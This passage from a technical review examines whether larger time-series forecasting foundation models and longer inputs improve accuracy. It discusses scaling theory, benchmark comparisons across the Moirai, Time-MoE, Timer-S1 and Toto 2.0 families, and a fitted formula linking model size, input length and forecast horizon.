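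Li and colleagues varied the number of layers in several models, on ETTm1 at 960 steps, and found no significant gain. But they did not vary the amount of data, so this was not a full test of a scaling law. Their result shows that a large network is often a poor choice for a small dataset, which could be true whether or not large networks do better with more data.

### What a longer input reveals

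Shi and colleagues developed a theory of how data, model size and input length jointly determine the error. They start from slices of a series, such as 336 hourly values. The level, trend and daily pattern of such a slice determine most of its values, so a shorter list of d numbers can describe it almost completely. They call d the intrinsic dimension and argue that it grows roughly in proportion to the input length.

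Some coordinates matter much more than others. The theory assumes that the variance along the i-th most important coordinate is proportional to i^(−α), where α is a property of the dataset. Shi and colleagues measured the variances and found roughly this pattern, with α below 2. How fast the variance falls also depends on how a model arranges the data. Ait Yahia and colleagues cite a result on the Traffic dataset in which two coordinates capture over 90% of the variance when the values are grouped by hour of the day, while ordinary patches need more than eleven. This helps explain how SparseTSF can forecast with only 925 parameters.

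The squared error then has two parts, one of which is the error of the best possible forecast from the visible past. This error comes from noise, which no amount of history could remove, and from coordinates that the input is too short to reveal. The variances of these hidden coordinates add up to a term proportional to 1 / d^(α−1). With α at 1.5, doubling d reduces this term to 71% of its previous value. A longer input therefore always lowers the irreducible error of the best forecast.

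The other part is the difference between the best possible forecast and the model's forecast. It usually grows with d, because the model has to use the same data to learn how the future depends on more coordinates.

### Plentiful data and scarce data

To estimate the learning error, Shi and colleagues picture a neural network as dividing the space of possible inputs into M regions, with a separate linear rule in each. M stands for the size of the model. If every region contains many training examples, the total error is approximately

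L = E₀ + P / d^(α−1) + Q × d² / M^(4/d) + V × M × d / D

If the model is so large that it memorises single examples, it forecasts from the most similar one it has seen, and the error is approximately

L = E₀ + P / d^(α−1) + R × d / D^(2/d)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d | number of coordinates that describe an input; grows with the input length |
| α | how fast the coordinates fall in importance |
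| M | number of regions, standing for model size |
| D | number of training examples |
| E₀ | error from noise that even an endless history would leave |
| V | variance of the noise in the values to be forecast |
| P | how strongly the future depends on the hidden coordinates |
| Q | how sharply the best forecasting rule bends |
| R | how fast the best forecast changes as the input changes |

The Q term is the error from approximating a curved relationship with linear rules. Using more regions makes each one smaller and reduces this error, but regions shrink very slowly when there are many dimensions. Doubling M halves M^(−4/d) when d is 4, but lowers it by only 7% when d is 40.

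The V term is the error added by having more regions. Each region has about D / M examples from which to estimate d weights per forecast value, so ordinary regression theory gives an error of V × d × M / D. A larger model does worse once this term grows faster than the Q term shrinks. The language-model formula of Hoffmann and colleagues has no equivalent of the V term, so adding parameters never increases the error it predicts.

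A linear model has a single region. If the best rule is close to a weighted sum of past values, Q is near zero and extra regions only add noise. Small models can therefore win either because there is little data or because the relationship is simple. A large network would need more data to catch up in the first case, but more data would help it little in the second.

The data-poor formula does not include model size. More data helps because the most similar past example gets closer, but this again happens slowly when there are many coordinates. Ten times the data lowers the R term by 68% when d is 4 and by 11% when d is 40.

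### Why there is a best input length

Each additional past value reveals a coordinate that matters less than the ones before it, so lengthening the input helps less and less. The error added by learning another coordinate does not shrink in the same way. Beyond the length where this added error equals the benefit, a longer input makes forecasts worse. More training data reduces the added error without changing the benefit, so the best input length grows.

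In a made-up example with α = 1.5, P = 1, and no noise floor or Q term, V × M / D is 0.001. Ten times as much data reduces it to 0.0001.

| Coordinates, d | Error | Error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.244 | 0.226 |
| 63 | 0.189 | 0.132 |
| 292 | 0.351 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 | 1.032 | 0.132 |

The best d rises from 63 to 292. In general, when noise dominates the learning error, the best d is proportional to (D / M)^(1/α), so a larger model should get a shorter input. Shi and colleagues find this counterintuitive. When the model is small for its data, the best d hardly depends on D. When data are scarce, the best d is proportional to ln D / ln ln D, so it rises by only 14% as D grows from 10,000 to 100,000 examples.

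Forecasting datasets contain fewer independent examples than they seem to. Developers cut training examples from a series with a sliding window that moves one step at a time. The year of hourly data in ETTh1 yields 8,113 windows with 336 past and 192 future values, but neighbouring windows are almost identical. Only about 26 336-value inputs fit into the year without overlapping. Shi and colleagues therefore take the number of independent examples to be proportional to D / l, where l is the input length, and use D / (M × l) as a rough guide to which of the two formulas applies. Doubling the input length therefore halves the number of independent examples and adds coordinates to learn.

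They assume this proportionality without deriving it. It best suits smooth, slowly changing series. If each value is a fixed multiple of the last one plus fresh noise, almost every step adds new information about the multiple, so dividing by l greatly understates the amount of data. Using the same weights for every variable, as many linear models do, can also enlarge the sample. On the Traffic dataset, this gives 862 series to learn from instead of one.

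### The experiments

Shi and colleagues trained linear models, simple layered networks, the convolutional network ModernTCN and the transformer iTransformer, each on one dataset at a time, with a forecast horizon of 192. When they varied the amount of training data, the error followed a power law with a floor:

loss = A + B / D^a

They compared this formula with a power law without a floor, a logarithmic curve and a quadratic one, using a score that penalises extra adjustable numbers. The power law with a floor scored best in ten of the twelve combinations of model type and dataset. It tied with the quadratic curve in one, and for iTransformer on ETTh2 the power law without a floor and the logarithmic curve did slightly better. So scaling with data does occur on single datasets, and these fits show a floor, unlike those of Edwards and colleagues.

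A formula of the same form described the gains from wider networks when there was enough data. On ETTm1, which has 240,000 training values, widening ModernTCN eventually made its forecasts worse. The network had overfitted, meaning it had learned accidental patterns in the training data that did not recur in the test data. Shi and colleagues note that stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting such patterns, might have prevented the harm, though not produced a gain.

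The best input length behaved much as the theory predicts. It grew with the amount of data. Once ModernTCN was too wide for its dataset, widening it further shortened the best input length, while the best length for a single-layer network hardly changed with width. The importance of coordinates falls much faster in the exchange-rate dataset, Exchange, than in ETTh1. A linear model did best with fewer than 30 past values on Exchange but more than 300 on ETTh1, even when it was trained on only 11% of the ETTh1 training data, about a sixth as much data as it had for Exchange.

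Shi and colleagues also removed detail from a 336-step input without shortening the time it covered. This improved forecasts on Weather and worsened them on Traffic, which has far more data. FITS similarly discards fast oscillations, so part of its success may come from having fewer coordinates to learn.

### Which assumptions carry the argument

The theory assumes that importance follows a power law, which makes the benefit of a longer input shrink, and the measurements support this assumption fairly well. It also assumes that shortening an input only hides some coordinates, and that training and test data follow the same patterns. If a series changes its behaviour over the years, the last assumption fails and old data could mislead a model.

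The assumption of equal-sized linear regions affects whether the theory predicts a best input length. In an appendix, Shi and colleagues let the model place its regions optimally, with smaller ones where data are common. With unlimited data, the error then falls steadily as the input grows, so there is no best length. Their experiments always found one, which they take as a sign that real networks divide the space poorly. For models that are small for their data, the best length may therefore reflect a weakness of current designs. The noise argument for large models on small datasets does not depend on this assumption. Several terms in the formulas are also upper limits used as estimates, so the theory predicts the direction of a change better than the exact best length.

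Shi and colleagues tested each model only on the dataset it was trained on. But they also trained a network on all eight datasets together and found a similar power law in its internal coordinates, so the theory may extend to mixed collections. If Dai and colleagues are right that foundation models must learn each series' dynamics from the input, these models have another reason to use a long input.

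### Tuned linear models and pretrained large ones

If each model has its own best input length, a comparison at one shared length can favour either side. In *How Good Can Linear Models Be for Time-Series Forecasting?*, Huang, Xu and Darlow (2026) instead tuned ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They varied the input length, the penalty strength, how they rescaled the input and the use of altered copies of the training data. The tuned models beat transformers and other neural networks on six of the eight standard datasets.

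The best input length varied widely between series, even within one dataset. Huang and colleagues fitted power laws relating it to the forecast horizon, with exponents from 0.46 on ETTm2 to −0.19 on Exchange and Traffic. By these fits, when the horizon is ten times longer, the best input is 2.9 times longer on ETTm2 but about 35% shorter on Traffic. The search covered linear models, so it doesn't show how much a transformer would gain from equally careful tuning.

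Careful tuning also helps on GIFT-Eval, a broader benchmark. *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks* reports that a well-tuned plain linear regression beats iTransformer and Chronos Base there.

In *Scaling Transformers for Time Series Forecasting*, Chakraborty, Delibasoglu and Heintz (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about size. They compared large pretrained models with small transformers trained from scratch, all with an input length of 672, and averaged the squared error over four horizons from 96 to 720. The table shows the best model of each kind when all the training data were available.

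| Dataset | Best pretrained model | Error | Best small transformer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | LLM4TS | 0.404 | FEDformer | 0.439 |
| ETTh2 | LLM4TS | 0.333 | iTransformer and PatchTST | 0.393 |
| ETTm1 | LLM4TS | 0.343 | ETSformer | 0.304 |
| ETTm2 | LLM4TS | 0.251 | iTransformer | 0.289 |
| Weather | LLM4TS | 0.233 | iTransformer | 0.252 |
| Electricity | GPT4TS | 0.166 | iTransformer | 0.181 |
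| Exchange | Timer | 0.381 | iTransformer | 0.377 |

The pretrained models win on five of the seven datasets, but it is hard to attribute this to their size. The comparison includes no linear model, and the two size groups overlap. The version of Moirai in the large group has 14 million parameters, fewer than the 20 million of PatchTST in the small group. The fixed input length may also have hurt some of the small transformers. Crossformer's error on ETTh2 was 2.768, seven times that of iTransformer.

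The results also don't show a clear benefit from pretraining on time series. LLM4TS and GPT4TS are both built on GPT-2, which was pretrained on text rather than time series. Timer had a higher error on five of the seven datasets when it was pretrained on other time series than when Chakraborty and colleagues trained it from scratch. On ETTh1, its error was 0.510 with pretraining and 0.393 without. Chakraborty and colleagues state the superiority of large models as a series of theorems, but they support these with the benchmark results instead of proofs.

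Other tests also give conflicting results. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) finds that foundation models adapted to new real-world data do not consistently beat smaller models built for the task by enough to justify their larger size. However, *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) reports that transformers outperform established methods on electricity demand. That study used an automated search to choose settings for each of its three datasets, including the input length of the linear models.

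## Do larger foundation models forecast better than smaller ones of the same family?

Developers often release foundation models of the same design in several sizes, and comparisons between the sizes give conflicting results. In several families, the largest model forecasts no better than the smallest, and sometimes worse. But in Toto 2.0, which the monitoring company Datadog released in June 2026, nearly every increase in size improved the forecasts. Differences in tuning, training method and the amount of data may all contribute to these conflicting results.

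### Where larger networks did no better

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *The Few Govern the Many*, call the failure of large forecasting models to beat small ones a scaling paradox. They built two families of models, each in four sizes. The first family adapts language models pretrained on text. The two smaller sizes use GPT-2, and the two larger ones use the newer Qwen-3. Most of each language model stays frozen while a small part is trained on time series. The other family consists of decoder-only transformers trained from scratch on time series, with 85 million, 128 million, 600 million and 1.73 billion parameters. Every model forecast the next 96 values from the previous 336.

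The team first trained each model on one dataset at a time, with 60,000 to 15 million values per dataset. They then trained the three larger sizes of each family on 41 datasets together, with up to 6 billion values. They also tested these models on eight datasets that were not in the training data. The table gives the average squared error.

| Family | Training data | Test data | Small | Base | Large |
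|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| language-model-based | one dataset | same dataset | 0.223 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| language-model-based | 41 datasets | familiar datasets | 0.237 | 0.226 | 0.223 |
| language-model-based | 41 datasets | new datasets | 0.746 | 0.748 | 0.749 |
| from scratch | one dataset | same dataset | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.254 |
| from scratch | 41 datasets | familiar datasets | 0.226 | 0.250 | 0.254 |
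| from scratch | 41 datasets | new datasets | 0.777 | 0.815 | 0.872 |

The single-dataset results are not surprising, because large networks easily overfit small datasets. The largest network trained from scratch has about 14,000 parameters for every value in ETTh1. Qiu and colleagues also trained some of the models on 20% to 100% of each dataset. More data helped both large and small networks, but the gap between them did not consistently narrow.

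The mixed training is closer to how developers build foundation models, and its results are less uniform than the word "paradox" suggests. On familiar datasets, the language-model-based family improved by about 6% from the small model to the large one. On new datasets, its error hardly changed. In the family trained from scratch, the large model's error was 12% to 13% higher than the small one's on both familiar and new datasets.

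Something in the training itself, and not overfitting alone, seems to have held back the largest network trained from scratch. Its error on familiar datasets was almost the same whether it was trained on single datasets or on the mixed collection, which is about 180 times larger than the nine single datasets combined. If the network had mainly lacked data, the mixed collection should have reduced its error.

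*Revealing Scaling Paradox in Large-scale Time Series Models*, the version of this work for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, slightly softens the main claim. It says that larger models do not *always* perform better, which fits the mixed-training results more closely.

### How few layers do most of the work

To find the cause, Qiu and colleagues looked at what each layer of their networks contributes. A transformer passes a list of vectors through its layers, and each layer adds to them. If a layer leaves the vectors almost unchanged, it probably matters little. In most layers of the larger networks, the vectors coming out were nearly identical to those going in.

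Each layer has several attention heads, which can pick up different patterns by weighting the patches differently. In the networks with 6 or 12 layers, the heads differed in the early layers but became nearly identical in the middle and later ones. In the networks with 28 layers, the heads were very similar in almost every layer.

Qiu and colleagues combined the two observations into a score for each layer:

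importance = (1 − R) × (1 − S)

R is the average similarity between the layer's output and the outputs of earlier layers, weighted toward the nearest ones. S is the average similarity between the layer's attention heads. Because the formula multiplies the two factors, a layer scores well only if its output differs from those of earlier layers and its heads differ from one another. For example, a layer with R = 0.6 and S = 0.5 scores 0.2, while one with R = 0.95 and S = 0.9 scores 0.005.

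The fifth of layers that move the vectors the least score zero. The team always kept the first and last layers. From the rest, they kept the highest-scoring layers until these made up a set share of the total score, mainly 85%, and removed the others. They then trained the shortened network further on the same data. The important layers were mostly near the beginning and the end.

The shortened networks kept 21% to 36% of their layers and were usually more accurate than the full ones. Qiu and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 12% and forecasts up to 2.7 times as fast, though some of the errors in their results fell by more than 12%. For example, the large language-model-based network, trained on one dataset at a time, kept 21% of its layers, and its squared error fell from 0.285 to 0.219.

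Part of this gain may come from the extra training, which the full networks in this comparison did not get. But a 28-layer network could exactly copy a 7-layer network of the same width if 21 of its layers added nothing to the vectors. In the family trained from scratch on mixed data, the large network had a squared error of 0.224 on familiar datasets with 7 of its layers, against 0.254 with all 28. The full network could therefore have made the better forecasts, but its original training did not produce the weights needed to make them.

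Removing layers from the large network reduced its squared error on new data from 0.872 to 0.821, but the small network with all its layers still did better, at 0.777.

The team then applied the method to eight published models. Four adapt GPT-2 to forecasting, and the other four are the foundation models Sundial, Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM. The foundation models kept about 27% of their layers on average and ran about 2.7 times as fast. In almost every comparison, their errors stayed the same or fell slightly. On the Weather dataset, for example, the squared error of the large Moirai model fell from 0.253 to 0.238.

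For this test, Qiu and colleagues adapted both the full and the reduced version of each foundation model to the dataset it would forecast. The results therefore show that a few layers are enough for one familiar dataset. A model that forecasts hundreds of unfamiliar datasets without further training might need more layers, since a layer that is useless for electricity demand could matter for hospital admissions.

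Redundant layers also don't prove that scaling has failed. Qiu and colleagues note that language models have many redundant parameters too, and those models still improve with size.

### The Moirai family

Moirai, from the software company Salesforce, is the best-known family in which size has not helped. *Time-MoE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the three sizes of first-generation Moirai, three sizes of Chronos and its own three models on the same standard datasets without further training. The table shows the squared error averaged over six datasets and four forecast horizons.

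| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai | 0.349 | 0.347 | 0.359 |
| Chronos | 0.428 | 0.429 | 0.416 |
| Time-MoE | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.322 |

The largest Moirai model was the worst of its family, while the largest Chronos model was 3% better than the smallest. The order can change on other data. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025), which tests models on time series from business process records, reports that the larger versions of Moirai 1.1 and Chronos-Bolt were usually more accurate. Newer models often beat older ones with more parameters.

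The second generation of Moirai gives a cleaner comparison of model sizes. In *Moirai 2.0*, Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025) replaced the encoder with a decoder-only design and collected 36 million series with about 295 billion values. They released the small model as the main version and trained two larger ones to see whether size would help. On GIFT-Eval, the forecasts got worse on both measures with each increase in size.

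| Parameters | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4 million | 0.728 | 0.516 |
| 87.1 million | 0.732 | 0.525 |
| 305 million | 0.743 | 0.530 |

The differences are small. The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, and its errors are 2% to 3% higher. The gap in MASE between the first two models is 0.5%, which could be due to chance in how training started. But if size reliably helped, the largest model should have been clearly better.

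Liu, Aksu and colleagues think the small model had already learned all it could from their data, so extra parameters added nothing. They suggest that larger models need more data, a different design or stronger regularisation. They note that other developers reported gains from larger models, and suspect that the outcome depends on whether data and parameters grow together.

The learning rate is another possible explanation. The Moirai 2.0 report gives a single maximum learning rate, 0.001. If all three models were trained at that rate, it may have suited the small one but been too high for the two larger ones. The same may have happened when Yao and colleagues retrained the first Moirai design.

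### Mixture-of-experts models

Some developers have tried to build much larger models without a matching increase in computation by using a mixture of experts. In this design, parts of each layer come in several versions, called experts, and a small component called the router selects only a few of them for each piece of input. Such a model therefore has two sizes, its total number of parameters and the number active for any one input.

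In 2024, Time-MoE became the first forecasting model to reach 2.4 billion parameters, of which 1.1 billion are active. The two smaller versions have 50 million and 200 million active parameters. Shi, Wang and colleagues trained all three for 100,000 steps on 309 billion values, and concluded that scaling laws apply to forecasting.

Their results support this only in part. The average squared error was 0.336 with both 50 million and 200 million active parameters, and 4% lower with the largest model. Compared with the smallest model, the largest had a higher average error on ETTh1 and ETTh2, but an error about 10% lower on ETTm1 and ETTm2. The paper nevertheless describes a continuous improvement across all datasets.

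The large model's advantage also shrank when Shi, Wang and colleagues briefly trained all three models on the datasets to be forecast. The average errors were then 0.306, 0.304 and 0.301, a difference of less than 2% between the smallest model and the largest. A large pretrained model may therefore be most useful when the user has no data for further training.

Timer-S1 is larger still, with 8.3 billion parameters, of which 750 million are active. Liu, Su and colleagues (*Timer-S1*, 2026) trained it on about a trillion values, some of them synthetic. They argue that forecasting models have been hard to scale because of how they produce long forecasts. A model that predicts only the next patch must use its own forecast as input for the patch after that, so its errors build up. A model that predicts many patches at once avoids this, but it uses no more computation for the distant future than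 for the next step.

Timer-S1 has 24 main blocks, each a transformer layer with 32 experts, that together forecast the next patch of 16 values. A chain of 16 more blocks follows, and each predicts one patch further ahead from the original input and the previous block's output. A forecast for a distant patch therefore passes through more layers than a forecast for the next one, and the model doesn't need to use its own predicted values as input.

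Liu, Su and colleagues varied the number of blocks of each kind and measured the error on GIFT-Eval after the first stage of training.

| Main blocks, with 16 further blocks | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.774 | 0.546 |
| 8 | 0.739 | 0.524 |
| 16 | 0.731 | 0.516 |
| 24 | 0.728 | 0.512 |
| 32 | 0.729 | 0.512 |

| Further blocks, with 24 main blocks | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.752 | 0.553 |
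| 4 | 0.737 | 0.528 |
| 8 | 0.727 | 0.520 |
| 16 | 0.728 | 0.512 |
| 24 | 0.738 | 0.518 |

Liu, Su and colleagues take these results to confirm the scaling law up to 8.3 billion parameters, but the gains had already become small before that point. Tripling the main blocks from 8 to 24 lowered both measures by about 2%. Going from 24 to 32 added about 1.7 billion parameters and made no difference. Increasing the number of further blocks from 16 to 24 made the forecasts slightly worse. Within this design and on this data, 8.3 billion parameters is close to the best size.

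A second experiment shows that the benefit of size can depend on what the model learns to predict. Liu, Su and colleagues found that going from 24 to 40 blocks raised CRPS (lower is better) from 0.547 to 0.556 when they trained networks to predict only the next patch, but lowered it from 0.515 to 0.506 when they trained them to predict many patches at once.

Timer-S1 itself, also with 40 blocks, scored 0.512 before two later stages of training and 0.485 after them. If the models trained to predict many patches at once did not have that later training, the new design has no proven advantage over those models.

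### How Datadog trained Toto 2.0

Khwaja and colleagues wanted one recipe that would work for networks of any size. Their main obstacle was the learning rate, because the best value can differ tenfold between narrow and wide networks. Tuning it separately for each size is slow, since one large model takes days to train. They therefore used u-μP, a way of setting up a network so that the best learning rate for a narrow version is also the best for a wide one.

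Wider networks need smaller training steps. Each unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, where n is the width of the previous layer. At the start of training, the weights are random, so many terms cancel and the sum grows only in proportion to √n. A training step changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes add up and their effect on the sum grows in proportion to n. A step size that is right for a network of width 256 is therefore about eight times too large for one of width 2,048.

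In u-μP, the network uses a weight W that is a fixed multiple of a stored number w:

W = A × w, with A proportional to 1/√n

Each training step changes the stored number by

C × Φ, with C proportional to η/√n

Here Φ is the direction of the step and η is the learning rate the developer chooses. The weight that the network uses changes by A × C × Φ, which is proportional to η × Φ / n. In a network eight times as wide, each weight moves an eighth as far, but there are eight times as many weights, so the effect on the sum stays the same. Similarly, the factor A keeps the random sums at a constant size at the start of training.

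Other parts of the network need other factors, so *u-μP* (2024), which introduced the method for networks in general, has separate rules for input, hidden and output weights. It also scales what each layer adds to the vectors in proportion to 1/√depth to keep deep networks stable. Khwaja and colleagues point out that u-μP does not guarantee that the setting for weight decay, which gradually pulls weights toward zero, will carry over.

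With this method, the team could search for good settings on a model with 10 million parameters, 12 layers and a width of 256. A trial run took a few hours. They searched in four rounds, first for architecture details, then for the training data mixture, the optimiser settings and how the learning rate falls at the end. In each round they kept the settings that gave the lowest errors on the validation part of GIFT-Eval. They chose a mixture of 42.5% Datadog monitoring data and 57.5% synthetic series. They then used the winning settings for all five sizes.

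Two other changes were meant to help large networks in particular. The previous Toto model predicted a mixture of probability distributions, and its training became unstable as the team enlarged it. Toto 2.0 predicts nine quantiles instead. The slope of the usual quantile loss depends on whether a forecast was too high or too low, but not on the size of the miss. Khwaja and colleagues argue that this makes it hard for the standard optimiser, AdamW, to choose step sizes. They switched to NorMuon, which balances the size of the steps across the units of each layer.

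The network also learns to fill in up to 16 consecutive hidden patches at once, so it can produce a long forecast in one pass instead of feeding its own predictions back in. This avoids the build-up of errors that Liu, Su and colleagues blame for poor scaling.

### What Toto 2.0 gained from size

Khwaja and colleagues report each model's average rank among the foundation models on a benchmark, where lower is better. BOOM is Datadog's own benchmark of monitoring data, such as processor use and error rates. The family's GIFT-Eval results are a stronger test of forecasting on unfamiliar data, because the models were not trained on any public datasets.

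| Parameters | Width | Layers | Time points seen in training | CRPS rank on BOOM | CRPS rank on GIFT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 256 | 4 | 3.40 trillion | 7.17 | – |
| 22 million | 512 | 6 | 3.40 trillion | 5.53 | 26.8 |
| 313 million | 1,024 | 24 | 5.04 trillion | 4.26 | 21.4 |
| 1 billion | 1,536 | 36 | 5.04 trillion | 3.96 | 21.1 |
| 2.5 billion | 2,048 | 48 | 5.04 trillion | 3.88 | 20.3 |

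Every increase in size improved the rank on both benchmarks, but not on TIME, a benchmark of 98 tasks from datasets that few models are likely to have seen. On TIME, the model with 2.5 billion parameters had the lowest CRPS and the best ranks. But the model with 313 million parameters ranked above the one with 1 billion on both CRPS and MASE, and had the lowest MASE in the family.

Size also helped in an artificial test of very long forecasts. Khwaja and colleagues added together three waves with periods of 20, 100 and 500 steps, and asked each model to continue the pattern for up to 8,192 steps, twice the length of the series it had trained on. The smallest model's forecasts soon turned flat or noisy. The 313-million-parameter model followed the pattern for 4,096 steps, and the two largest models followed it to the end. Even the largest lost some detail, and a well-fitted classical seasonal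 model would have continued such a pattern cleanly.

The three larger models trained for 600,500 steps and saw about 50% more data than the two smaller ones, which stopped at 400,000 steps because they had converged. The comparison between 22 million and 313 million parameters therefore mixes the effects of size and data. If the smaller models did converge, more steps would have helped them little, and most of the performance gap comes from size. Training the 22-million-parameter model for the full 600,500 steps would show whether this is true.

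Some of the comparisons are between models trained on the same amount of data. This is true of the models with 4 million and 22 million parameters, and the larger one did clearly better on BOOM. The three largest models were also trained on the same amount of data as each other. From 313 million to 2.5 billion parameters, the rank improved from 4.26 to 3.88 on BOOM and from 21.4 to 20.3 on GIFT-Eval. So size does help on its own, but 5.4 of the 6.5 places that the family gains on GIFT-Eval come from the step from 22 million to 313 million parameters, where the amount of data also differs.

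### Did earlier families fail because of poor tuning?

Khwaja and colleagues found the best settings on a model with 10 million parameters and did not tune their large models separately. If anything, this should favour the small models. The large ones still improved, which suggests that large forecasting networks work well once the learning rate suits their width. The results of Qiu and colleagues also support this, since their large networks performed worse than a few of the networks' own layers could.

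But Toto 2.0 also differs from earlier families in its optimiser, its output, its training data and its way of predicting many patches at once. Experiments on Timer-S1 show that the method of predicting many patches can by itself determine whether a larger network does better, so Toto 2.0's success can't be credited to u-μP alone. A direct test would be to retrain the three Moirai 2.0 models on their original data with a well-chosen learning rate for each. If the largest then forecast best, tuning was the problem. If it still forecast worst, Liu, Aksu and colleagues' explanation that there was nothing more to learn from the data would be much more plausible.

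The amount of data also differs enormously between the families. The next table compares the largest model of each.

| Model | Parameters | Time points for training | Points per parameter | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, from scratch | 1.73 billion | 6 billion | 3.5 | worse |
| Time-MoE | 2.4 billion | 309 billion | 130 | better on average, worse on two of six datasets |
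| Timer-S1 | 8.3 billion | 1.03 trillion | 120 | better up to 24 main blocks, then flat |
| Moirai 2.0 | 305 million | 295 billion | 970 | worse |
| Toto 2.0 | 2.5 billion | 5.04 trillion | 2,000 | better, with one exception |

The figures for Toto 2.0 count every value the model processed, including any repeats, while the other figures give the size of the dataset. Even so, the largest network of Qiu and colleagues had several hundred times less data per parameter than the largest Toto model. Their experiment is good evidence that adding parameters alone does not improve a forecasting model, but we can infer little from it about what a network of that size could do with trillions of values.

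Data per parameter does not fully explain which models improve with size. Moirai 2.0 had about eight times as many data points per parameter as Time-MoE or Timer-S1 by this count, yet it was the one that got worse with size. Counting only active parameters narrows the gap for Time-MoE and puts Timer-S1 ahead of Moirai 2.0, at about 1,400 points per parameter. The variety of the data may matter more than the amount, since a model learns little more from a million nearly identical series than from a few.

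Experiments that vary both model size and the amount of training data suggest that data matter more. *QuitoBench* (2026) compares three sizes and three amounts of training data for two designs, a small transformer of about a million parameters and the 200-million-parameter foundation model TimesFM-2.5. Both improved far more with more data than with more parameters. Shi, Wang and colleagues also found that more training data improved Time-MoE at every size.

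### What a rank leaves out

In the launch announcement for Toto 2.0, Khwaja and colleagues wrote that they saw "no sign of saturation at 2.5B". Ranks are a poor way to judge whether the gains from size are levelling off. A model's rank on each task is its position among all the models in the table, and the benchmark averages these ranks across tasks. If one model beats another on every task and no other model falls between them, their average ranks differ by one place, whether the gap in accuracy is 0.1% or 20%. A model's rank can also change when a developer adds another model to the table, even though its own forecasts stay the same.

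Toto 2.0's results on GIFT-Eval show that gains in rank can be out of proportion to reductions in error. By the CRPS values that Meyer and colleagues collected, going from 22 million to 313 million parameters raised the model 5.4 places and lowered its error by 3.0%. Going from there to a billion parameters raised it only 0.3 places but lowered the error by 0.6%. Going to 2.5 billion raised it 0.8 places, more than twice as many, but lowered the error by slightly less, 0.5%.

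## How much does a larger model gain, and does it need a longer history?

Error falls by about 3% for every tenfold increase in parameters, according to a formula that Dai and colleagues fitted to 21 released foundation models. The gain is somewhat larger when the model receives a longer input. A longer input, up to a few thousand time points, often helps more than a larger model.

### One formula for size, input length and horizon

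Dai and colleagues ran models with 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters on 23 GIFT-Eval tasks that offered more than 1,000 past values. All but four tasks have data at intervals of an hour or less. Inputs ran from 128 to 8,192 values and most horizons from 48 to 720 steps, which gave 18,768 combinations of model, task, input length and horizon. Averaging over tasks reduced these to 1,070 points, to which the team fitted

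ln R = c + α ln H − γ ln L − β ln N ln L + q (ln L)²

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| R | the model's MASE divided by that of the seasonal naive forecast | – |
| N | parameters in use for each input, in millions | – |
| L | input length | – |
| H | forecast horizon | – |
| c | overall level of error | 0.966 |
| α | how fast R rises with the horizon | 0.0429 |
| γ | initial benefit of a longer input | 0.362 |
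| β | benefit of size, which grows with input length | 0.001846 |
| q | how quickly the benefit of a longer input fades | 0.0222 |

Making the horizon ten times longer raises R by about 10%. Since R is relative to the seasonal naive forecast at the same horizon, the models lose part of their advantage over that forecast at long horizons.

Model size N appears only in the β term, multiplied by the logarithm of the input length L, so at a fixed input length the formula is a power law in N with exponent β ln L. This exponent is 0.0115 for 512 past values and 0.0154 for 4,096, so a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the error by 2.6% and 3.5% respectively. Going from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters lowers it by about 9% at an input length of 4,096. The formula gives the following values of R for a horizon of 96.

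| Input length | 4 million parameters | 100 million | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.780 | 0.751 | 0.724 |
| 2,048 | 0.721 | 0.689 | 0.658 |
| 4,096 | 0.715 | 0.681 | 0.648 |
| 8,192 | 0.726 | 0.688 | 0.652 |

For a model with 100 million parameters, extending the input from 512 to 4,096 values also lowers the error by 9%. By this formula, making the input eight times as long lowers the error as much as using 600 times as many parameters.

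The benefit of a longer input ends where the curve is flat, at

L* = exp((γ + β ln N) / 2q)

The best input length, L*, is about 3,500 values for a model with 1 million parameters and 4,800 for one with 2.5 billion. Larger models can thus use a slightly longer history, with ten times the parameters raising L* by 10%. Shi and colleagues also found a best input length for models trained on one dataset, where it depended on the amount of training data.

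### Testing the size effect

Dai and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with measured errors and with two simpler predictions. One left out model size, and the other gave the same value for every point. The table shows how far each prediction was from R on average.

| Test | Points | Full formula | Without size | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points used in the fit | 1,070 | 10.13% | 9.96% | 14.83% |
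| Other developers' public GIFT-Eval results | 111 | 12.82% | 13.01% | 16.92% |
| Toto 2.0, after a fit without Toto 2.0 | 150 | 11.53% | 11.84% | 17.10% |

The formula's typical error is larger than the 9% effect of going from the smallest model to the largest. Leaving model size out of the formula makes almost no difference to its accuracy, so nearly all of its predictive power comes from input length and horizon. The formula would be little help in choosing between two particular models.

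The prediction is more accurate on averages. When the team averaged the Toto 2.0 results over five horizons, the resulting curve of error against model size differed from the prediction by an average of 1.09% at an input length of 2,048 and 1.50% at 4,096. If the error falls by about 9% across the family, a flat line at the best possible height would miss by about 3%. The predicted slope therefore adds information, although each curve has only five points and both come from one family.

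The coefficient β is also uncertain. When the team resampled the 15 underlying datasets 1,000 times, 95% of the estimates lay between 0.0009 and 0.0032. At an input length of 4,096, this means that ten times the parameters could lower the error by 1.7% to 6.0%. This range reflects only the choice of datasets, and a different set of models might widen it.

### Does size help more with a longer input?

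The formula has no separate term for size, so any benefit of size must grow with input length. Whatever the value of β, the exponent at 4,096 values is 1.33 times the exponent at 512. Dai and colleagues chose this form because the gains they measured within families tended to grow with input length. They also tried adding a separate size term, which would let the gain stay nearly constant. On datasets left out of the fit, the two versions had prediction errors of 11.77% and 11.78%, too close to show which is better.

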